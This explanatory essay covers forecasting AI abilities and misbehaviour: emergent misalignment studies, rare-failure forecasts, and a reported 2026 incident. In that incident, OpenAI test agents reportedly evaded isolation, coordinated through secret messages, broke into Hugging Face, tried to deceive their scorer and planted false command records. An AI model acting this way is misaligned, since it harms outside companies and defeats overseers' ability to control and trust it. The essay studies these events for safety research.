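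The training loss could order the models equally well, but only about 50 steps before the ability appeared, when the change was already under way. A fixed guess is a tougher comparison, since guessing 6,525 steps for every model would never have been wrong by more than 875. Howe's forecasts gave a range only 300 steps wide, and the results for 15 models not used to set that range all fell inside it. He then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on more models. It was right for all ten wider models and for nine of the ten trained on another artificial language.

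To test the warning sign for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability, for example because their text contained no repetition. There were no false alarms in the original language. He then designed a language in which knowing the previous word is useful for other reasons, and the earlier head formed in all ten of these models. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement on repeated text, removed these false alarms. The rule of 975 steps also failed when the learning rate changed, because the whole process became slower, but the warning still came at a nearly constant proportion of the way to the ability, about 84%.

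Howe's work is a single-author preprint. He recorded his predictions in his own public files and trained the models on one graphics card. The work covers one simple ability, whose mechanism other researchers had already explained. In public models from three families, the earlier head also formed before the ability, but nobody has tested such forecasts on a large commercial model. Howe acknowledges that no one knows the precursors of most abilities that worry people. A company that trains its largest model once also has no set of 30 similar runs to show how long the warning lasts.

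### A named ability and a test for it

These forecasts of task performance require someone to name an ability and find a way to measure it. The makers of AI Dungeon could not have used any of them to foresee what players would do with the game, because they had no test for conversation outside the story. A forecaster can ask when models will find security flaws without knowing how they will do it, although a precursor forecast does need an explanation of the mechanism. The fine-tuning method also needs examples with known answers.

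A developer can predict a model's loss without listing its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. The developer can therefore find the cheaper of two designs by predicting loss alone, but she can't learn from that prediction which abilities the models will share.

The test itself can also be wrong. OpenAI found faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified by examining problems that strong models kept failing even though they already solved most of the others. When every model scores zero, it is much harder to tell a faulty test from a difficult one.

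## Predicting a model's behaviour before training or release

A developer can test whether a model can solve equations by giving it some. Behaviour is harder to test, because the developer may never try the situation that brings it out. A discovery in early 2025 showed how easily developers can miss such a situation.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others encouraged users to harm themselves, though nothing like this appeared in the training examples. Copies fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, did not behave this way. The researchers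 called the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning bad behaviour across many topics after fine-tuning on examples with a narrow flaw.

The rate of bad answers depends heavily on the questions. The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the team selected because they brought out interesting behaviour. The rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The rate also depends on how answers are scored. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the usual method counts several kinds of answer that aren't really examples of the effect. Under that method, a small model looked misaligned even after fine-tuning on harmless real-life data.

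### Whether anyone expected it

Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that before the emergent misalignment result came out, his team had run "a little survey" asking researchers to predict the outcome without telling them what it was. They did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study, also cites the survey as showing that experts found the effect highly unexpected.

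Evans also said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. But in 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user means no harm. Someone who knew this could have expected GPT-4o to refuse fewer dangerous requests after training on insecure code, though they would have had little reason to expect it to volunteer a wish to rule over humans.

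### Explanations after the event

Evans offered an explanation in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning rewards the model for malicious behaviour in code, and nothing in the examples pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to check which of 2.1 million features had become more active after fine-tuning. The feature that affected misalignment most, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the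 original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a nasty character who would give that advice, and so to show that character's other habits as well.

A reader judges characters in a similar way. Suppose one programmer in 100 is malicious, and malicious programmers put a flaw in half of their programs, while the others do so in 1%. After one flawed program, the chance that the programmer is malicious is 34%. After a second flawed program by the same programmer, the chance is 96%, and the reader would expect the programmer to behave badly outside work too.

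Someone could have made this argument in 2024, without the experiment. But they could have argued just as plausibly for the opposite result, because the smallest change that fits the examples is to write flawed code and leave everything else alone. The persona explanation became convincing only after Wang and colleagues had found the feature and altered it. Nor can we tell from the explanation how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

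The toxic persona feature gives an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test. A developer could therefore detect problems that ordinary questions miss, but only after fine-tuning the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein think models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned because they are trained for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated this with a second random seed. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code gave significantly worse answers than the version trained on secure code. Two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned with both seeds. Three others were misaligned with only one.

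The researchers also tested copies saved during training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the team could have stopped training early enough to avoid it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

"Overtrained" is a slightly odd word, because each model saw every example only once. A copy that shows no significant misalignment may also have a little that the test was too small to detect. The main problem is that the explanation fails on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without a large loss of task performance. They attribute this to the close connection between medical advice and test questions about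 harm and safety. Model size isn't a reliable guide either. Wang and colleagues mention another team whose model gave bad answers 40% of the time with only 14 billion parameters.

A forecaster in 2026 can still do better than one in early 2025. She would expect training on reckless medical advice to corrupt most models, and training on insecure code to corrupt mainly very large ones. She might also be able to predict where the damage will show, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could predict a model's detailed scores on test questions after fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. None of the several learning schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour for the same success at the narrow task, which makes the problem look harder to train away than Schreiber and Goldstein suggest.

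### Rare failures among many queries

Tests can also miss bad behaviour that is rare. A developer may try a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to forecast failures that don't appear in the test.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular bad behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so asking only once would probably miss the bad behaviour. A developer can estimate the probability by asking many times, or calculate the probability of one exact answer directly from the model.

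She then ranks the queries by elicitation probability. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches, so that *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 queries. The forecast depends on how *Q*(*n*) grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, shows that the largest values in big samples usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel and apply it to the score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. For large *n* this gives

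log(1/*n*) = *a* × [−log(−log *Q*(*n*))] + *b*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten riskiest test queries. Since *a* is negative, one can rearrange the formula as

−log *Q*(*n*) = *K* / *n*^*c*

with *c* = −1/*a* and *K* = e^(*b*/*a*). The left side is the surprise of getting the bad answer from the riskiest query. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies this surprise by the same fraction.

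Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 512, or 9 bits of surprise. The tenth riskiest, which represents the riskiest query in a sample of 100, has a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore multiplies the surprise of the riskiest query by three-quarters, and she can extrapolate to larger samples by applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase.

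| Number of queries | Surprise of a bad answer from the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 bits | 1 in 4,096 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 bits | 1 in 512 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.8 bits | 1 in 108 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 bits | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 3.8 bits | 1 in 14 |

If the same rule held for all queries, asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would produce no failures 98% of the time. Asking a million queries once each would produce about 17 failures.

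Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including samples of 100, the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so an error of that size was still small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, had larger errors and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

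In a second experiment, which involved no attempts at misuse, the team gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14, only slightly lower than the simpler method's 0.18.

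The largest forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many queries as the samples behind them. Real use involves far more queries, and checking a forecast for billions of them would cost too much. The formula also always predicts that a behaviour with a rising trend will eventually become easy to produce, because the surprise approaches zero and the elicitation probability approaches one as *n* grows.

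All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. A company can sample queries from its existing users, but people who want to misuse a model change their wording until something works, and users find new purposes for new capabilities. Each forecast also uses only ten queries, so it can change depending on which ones are sampled.

### Reading the training data first

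Jones and colleagues need a finished model to query, but anyone who wants to prevent emergent misalignment would prefer to know before training whether a set of examples is dangerous. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a dataset for fine-tuning it and a failure mode, such as flattery, deception or seeking power. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure noticeably more common.

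To establish the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and checked for 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets contained a deliberate flaw in a single field, such as business advice that praises bad ideas. Six contained harmless questions and answers, and the other 16 came from real training collections, most with bad examples mixed in. For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad option and asked the model each question 20 times. The answer counted as "yes" if the model chose the bad options significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes.

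The main measure is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. Suppose the forecasts for two "yes" cases are 60% and 30%, and those for three "no" cases are 50%, 20% and 10%. There are six pairs, and only the pair of 30% and 50% is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every forecast would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. The Brier score measures how close the forecasts are to the actual outcomes.

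The team tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets that had not been used to develop the method. The answer was "yes" for 95 of the 426 questions (22%).

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the leading models asked directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 | |
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier questions and answers | 0.682 | 0.165 |
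| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula combining the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The formula in the last row takes four signals that are available before training. The first is how often the failure mode had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. For the second, one AI model reads samples of the dataset and writes a report on its flaws, and a reader model then scores how consistently the examples push towards the failure in question. The third is the highest such score for any of the 16 failure modes, a measure of how bad the data is in general. The last is how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning. The researchers combined the four with logistic regression:

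probability = *σ*(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the signals, and *σ* again turns the sum into a probability. The team chose the weights *w* to fit 2,336 earlier results from weaker models.

Of the two scores from reading the data, the formula relies almost entirely on the third signal, which measures the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. This fits the persona explanation, in which bad examples activate a generally bad character. A model's own earlier answers were of little use, with an AUROC of 0.410 when used alone.

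The formula's Brier score of 0.134 is better, but not enormously better, than the 0.173 earned by answering "22%" to every question, which would require knowing that share in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the formula but scored worse than the constant 22% because its probabilities were badly off.

The 426 questions also provide less evidence than 426 independent questions would. They come from only nine datasets and 27 model-dataset pairs, and a badly flawed dataset tends to produce many "yes" answers at once. The published margin of error treats the questions as independent, so it is probably too narrow. However, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when the researchers divided the models and datasets in other ways.

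A larger doubt is that picking a bad option on a multiple-choice question is not the same as misbehaving in a conversation. Chen and colleagues examined this by using the signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on the cleaned data did less harm than fine-tuning on the original data in all four models they tried. In open conversations run by an automated auditor, GPT-4.1's score for bad behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the original, a difference that could be due to chance. All the fine-tuning also used datasets of about 1,000 examples, far smaller than those a company uses for a whole post-training stage, and none of it used reinforcement learning.

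### Which values go together

Developers also train models towards good behaviour, which can have side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They examine whether a model's internal representations of values can predict such effects.

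Researchers took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and measured how each copy's choices changed on all 66. The test used situations in which two values lead to different actions. If a copy trained on honesty chose the considerate action more often than before, for example, the training had carried over to considerateness.

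To predict how training on one value would affect others, the team had each original model process answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. The average difference in the network's activity between the two sets gives a direction for that value, called a persona vector. The team predicted that training on one value would strengthen others whose vectors point in a similar direction.

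The rank correlation between similarity and the measured effects was 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, so a developer who judges by wording which values belong together will learn almost nothing about how training on one affects another. Examples of the behaviour were much more informative than descriptions, even without access to the model's internal activity.

A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect considerateness more than the reverse. This asymmetry limits any method based on similarity to a correlation of about 0.89, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The vectors were similar across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.84, which suggests that a developer might learn something about a large model from a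 small one. The method requires access to the network's internal activity, but Chen and colleagues' forecaster does not, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, and none of these forecasting methods would have found it unless someone had asked the right question. Jones and colleagues must define a bad answer before they can calculate its probability. Chen and colleagues' list of 16 failure modes includes deception and power-seeking partly because earlier researchers had seen or feared them. Liu and colleagues can predict changes only in the 66 values they measure.

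Wang and colleagues came closest to searching without a list. They repeated their comparison of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using only the training examples, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity had increased most. A researcher reading through those 100 might have become suspicious without knowing what to look for. However, the team still needed a test for bad behaviour to show that a feature causes it.

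Chen and colleagues propose predicting whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour from the signal for its strongest bad tendency. To test whether this works on unfamiliar failures, they suggest fitting the formula without some of the 16 failure modes, then checking whether it still flags datasets that cause them. This experiment has not been done, and the people running it would already know about the failures left out.

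## What deployed AI systems did, compared with what was predicted

Researchers who forecast behaviour in a laboratory choose the model, the data and the failure they are looking for. Events outside the laboratory are a harder test, because nobody arranged them to suit a forecast. Two events of 2026 are well documented. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at computer security that the company decided not to release it to the public. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself over many steps, running programs and reading the results.)

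Both cases differed from ordinary product use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and most of the agents in the break-in were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap in cyber capabilities" over earlier models. In Anthropic's tests, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. A company can gain from describing its own product as dangerously powerful, so tests by outsiders matter.

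One outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

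Complete attacks rose from none to three in ten, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 of 32 with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, to 22 with Mythos Preview. Counting only complete attacks made the new ability look sudden and would have given no warning of it, just as strict scoring had hidden the early progress of small models in arithmetic. A forecaster who counted steps could have seen that a moderately better model would sometimes reach the end.

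The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several security tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June.

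Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit flaws that have already been identified. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending that trend would have predicted a score this high in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

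This jump is small compared with those in earlier technologies, since AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. It is also smaller than the error in METR's long-run trend, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours 13 months earlier than that trend predicted. But Epoch AI drew its trend line in June 2026. A forecaster in January would have had to choose the same starting year without knowing how well it would work. The AI Digest's respondents had already underestimated Cybench scores for 2025.

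Sceptics likened Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5 because some testers had used an early version, which really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two companies' models. The two versions could perform very differently. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but according to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the April version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

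The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

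Anthropic also says its model's general gains were above its earlier trend. Early signs during training gave the company some warning of very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. But the signs it describes were of general strength, and its evidence for the flaws in browsers and operating systems is its own testing of the model.

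### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, is a set of 898 real software flaws. An agent must use a given flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw could not be used in the required way. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

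In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers and had not known that they were hacking. The later investigation, which drew on the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes while working on a problem), contradicts both points. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer so that they could fool it.

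OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Any of these agents could have submitted its calculated flag and passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' text shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, and another that called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Refusals were rare, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

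These findings have unusual limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. They warn that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had planted false records of commands while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The numbers of agents and messages are probably sound, but the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do are less certain.

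### What people knew by June

AI systems were already known to cheat on tests. OpenAI recalls a program from about ten years earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled the course, collecting the same targets repeatedly. More recent models cheat in more elaborate ways. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of agents' successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. In April, Anthropic had warned that Mythos Preview's misaligned actions, though rare, could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

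On 11 June Epoch AI published an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that only 60 to 70% of the test's flaws could be exploited in the intended way, so about a third of the tasks were probably impossible.

OpenAI had the best evidence. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during the research model's training. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. The security team's rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the team's leaders did not know what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had a new message board.

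Someone who knew all of this in early July should have assigned a high probability to more cheating and more secret messages, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion in time.

The scale and organisation of the attack were much harder to foresee. Earlier examples of cheating mostly involved one agent and one task. In July, hundreds of agents with different tasks divided up the work, gave each other assignments and set up rules for vetoing risky plans. A few began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents are meant to work in teams. That is plausible, but like the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, it came after the event. Before July, someone could have argued just as well that agents trained to use an official channel would keep to it.

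A forecaster would also have needed to guess the agents' motive, which was even stranger. They attacked another company to defeat a check that didn't exist.

### An argument from 2008

Long before any AI system could break into a company, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such systems would try to. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which he described in a ten-minute talk in 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

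Omohundro assumed that an intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A chess-playing robot would therefore try to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. It would also try to acquire more energy, matter and computing time to play better, regardless of who gets hurt, and would treat any barriers as "problems to solve". The same reasoning should apply to almost any goal, since it doesn't depend on chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in almost every sufficiently powerful system unless its designers took care to prevent them.

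He also expected such systems to make their goals consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend money travelling in circles forever. He thought a system that can change its own code would remove such inconsistencies and end up with a fixed measure of success that it protects.

| What Omohundro expected | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
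| Breaking into other machines | Agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network |
| Acquiring resources | Agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights |
| Working around barriers | Agents repeatedly got around the controls meant to isolate them |
| Copying itself to other machines | OpenAI's account describes no attempt |
| Resisting being switched off | Some agents deliberately risked ending their own runs |
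| Protecting its measure of success | Agents tried to corrupt the scorer |

The top half of the table is impressive for a talk given in 2008, when no AI system could do any of these things. The talk gave no date or probability, so it is impossible to calculate how much the events of July should have surprised Omohundro.

Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would resist being switched off fits the agents' behavior less well. Some agents ran experiments to learn about the scorer that were likely to ruin their own tasks or end their own runs. Other agents had recruited them, sometimes with pressure. Many of the recruits gave up little, because they had little working time left or had concluded that they could no longer pass. But one with a very large remaining budget hesitated and then agreed to end its run. These agents may have been serving a goal they shared with the group, as a defender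 of Omohundro could argue, but his talk makes no exception for agents that sacrifice themselves for a shared goal.

The agents' attempts to fool the scorer are also hard to compare with what was predicted. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that systems would protect their measurements of success from corruption. But Omohundro's talk makes an exception for a robot whose goal is to raise the number on its internal counter of games won. That robot would stop playing chess and change the number. The agents' conduct therefore fits the argument if their goal was a passing score, but contradicts it if their goal was to solve the task. Nobody wrote either goal into them, so anyone can make the argument fit by choosing the goal afterwards.

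### The ordinary explanation

A sceptic can explain the break-in by how OpenAI trained and tested the model, without any general theory of goals. OpenAI rewarded its models for success, sometimes including success by cheating, and it found that training had reinforced the cheating. It also found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company then gave that model impossible tasks, a lot of time and a poorly sealed test environment. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

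OpenAI had also left out the protections it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, it found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its chain-of-thought monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the original tests.

This explanation accounts for when and where the incident happened much better than Omohundro's does. It also suggests that the risk in everyday use is much lower than the July events imply. Most of the agents took no part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board, though many of the others may never have found it.

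The test's misconfiguration explains how the agents could get out of the test environment, but not why most of those that used the board joined an attack on a company unconnected with their task. Many of them had written that it was out of bounds.

The "ordinary reward-seeking" explanation also overlaps with Omohundro's account. Collecting passwords to get a better score is close to what he meant when he said that resources help with almost any goal. The two explanations differ on the cause. The sceptic thinks the conduct comes from particular rewards in training, and that better rewards would remove it. On Omohundro's account, it comes from pursuing goals effectively, so it should appear under many kinds of training and grow as systems become more capable.

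### Whether the break-in confirms the argument

An event supports an argument only if it was more likely with the argument right than with it wrong. Suppose that in January 2026 a reader thinks Omohundro is as likely to be right as wrong. She gives a break-in of this kind during the year a probability of 20% if he is right and 10% if he is wrong. After the break-in, her confidence in him should be

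0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 67%

If the year had passed quietly, it should have been

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 47%

One quiet year would have lowered her confidence in the argument by only three points, but ten such years, with systems just as capable, would have lowered it to 24%. She can't treat the break-in as strong evidence if she would have treated a quiet year as no evidence at all. If a quiet year is equally likely whether or not the argument is right, then so is a break-in, and her confidence should stay at 50% after one happens.

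The result depends heavily on the 10%. A reader who accepts the ordinary explanation might think that careless tests and badly chosen rewards would produce a break-in almost as often without general drives as with them. If she puts that probability at 18% instead of 10%, the event raises her confidence only from 50% to 53%.

Omohundro's defenders have good reasons to discount most of the years without incidents. Between 2008 and the early 2020s, no AI system could have broken into a company, whatever its tendencies. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, adds that an AI that might lose a conflict with humanity has less reason to start one than an AI that is sure to win. Good behaviour by moderately powerful systems is therefore weak evidence about very powerful ones. But together, these points mean that very little of what happened before 2026 could have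 counted against Omohundro's argument.

How much the break-in supports Omohundro also depends on which version of his claim is meant. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed it as a prediction in *AI prediction case study 5*, more than a decade before the incident. They separated the claim that AI systems *could* develop such drives from the claim that they very likely *would*. They thought the reasoning alone made the first claim nearly certain, so the break-in adds little to it beyond a vivid example.

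They found the stronger claim plausible but unproven. People, for instance, have goals, yet many turn down power and money. A system also doesn't have to become perfectly consistent just because others could exploit its inconsistencies, since people are inconsistent too and rarely lose everything as a result. The July incident is some evidence for the stronger claim, but it mostly involved one model from one company, working on one kind of task. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the communication seems less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's training.

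OpenAI is now rewarding its models for stopping and reporting a broken task instead of working around it. Even if this succeeds, it won't settle the disagreement, because Omohundro expected drives only where designers don't counteract them. A more informative test would be to train capable models on hard tasks without that correction, while making sure that cheating never earns a reward. Unlike Omohundro, the sceptic would expect such models to leave other people's computers alone.

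## What counts as evidence for a technology that does not exist yet

The calculation about Omohundro's argument began with a guess that he was as likely to be right as wrong. Some critics of AI warnings think nobody has grounds for such a number, so governments should ignore it. Others reply that everyone has to begin with some estimate, and that theory, trends and comparisons with earlier cases are good reasons to revise it. The two sides disagree about what "evidence" means as well as about AI.

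### Three ways to justify a probability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by citing past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024).

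An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

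Theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimate of extinction risk, so they do not require direct observation of the event being forecast. But the future of AI depends on inventions and politics, and nobody has a tested model of either.

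The remaining evidence is the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

Forecasters' past scores are not enough to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score.

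That number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck affects each set separately. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only some 800 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About four of the 800 events would happen, while the second forecaster would predict eight. So exaggeration of small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction, and extinction forecasts can't be tested on 800 cases.

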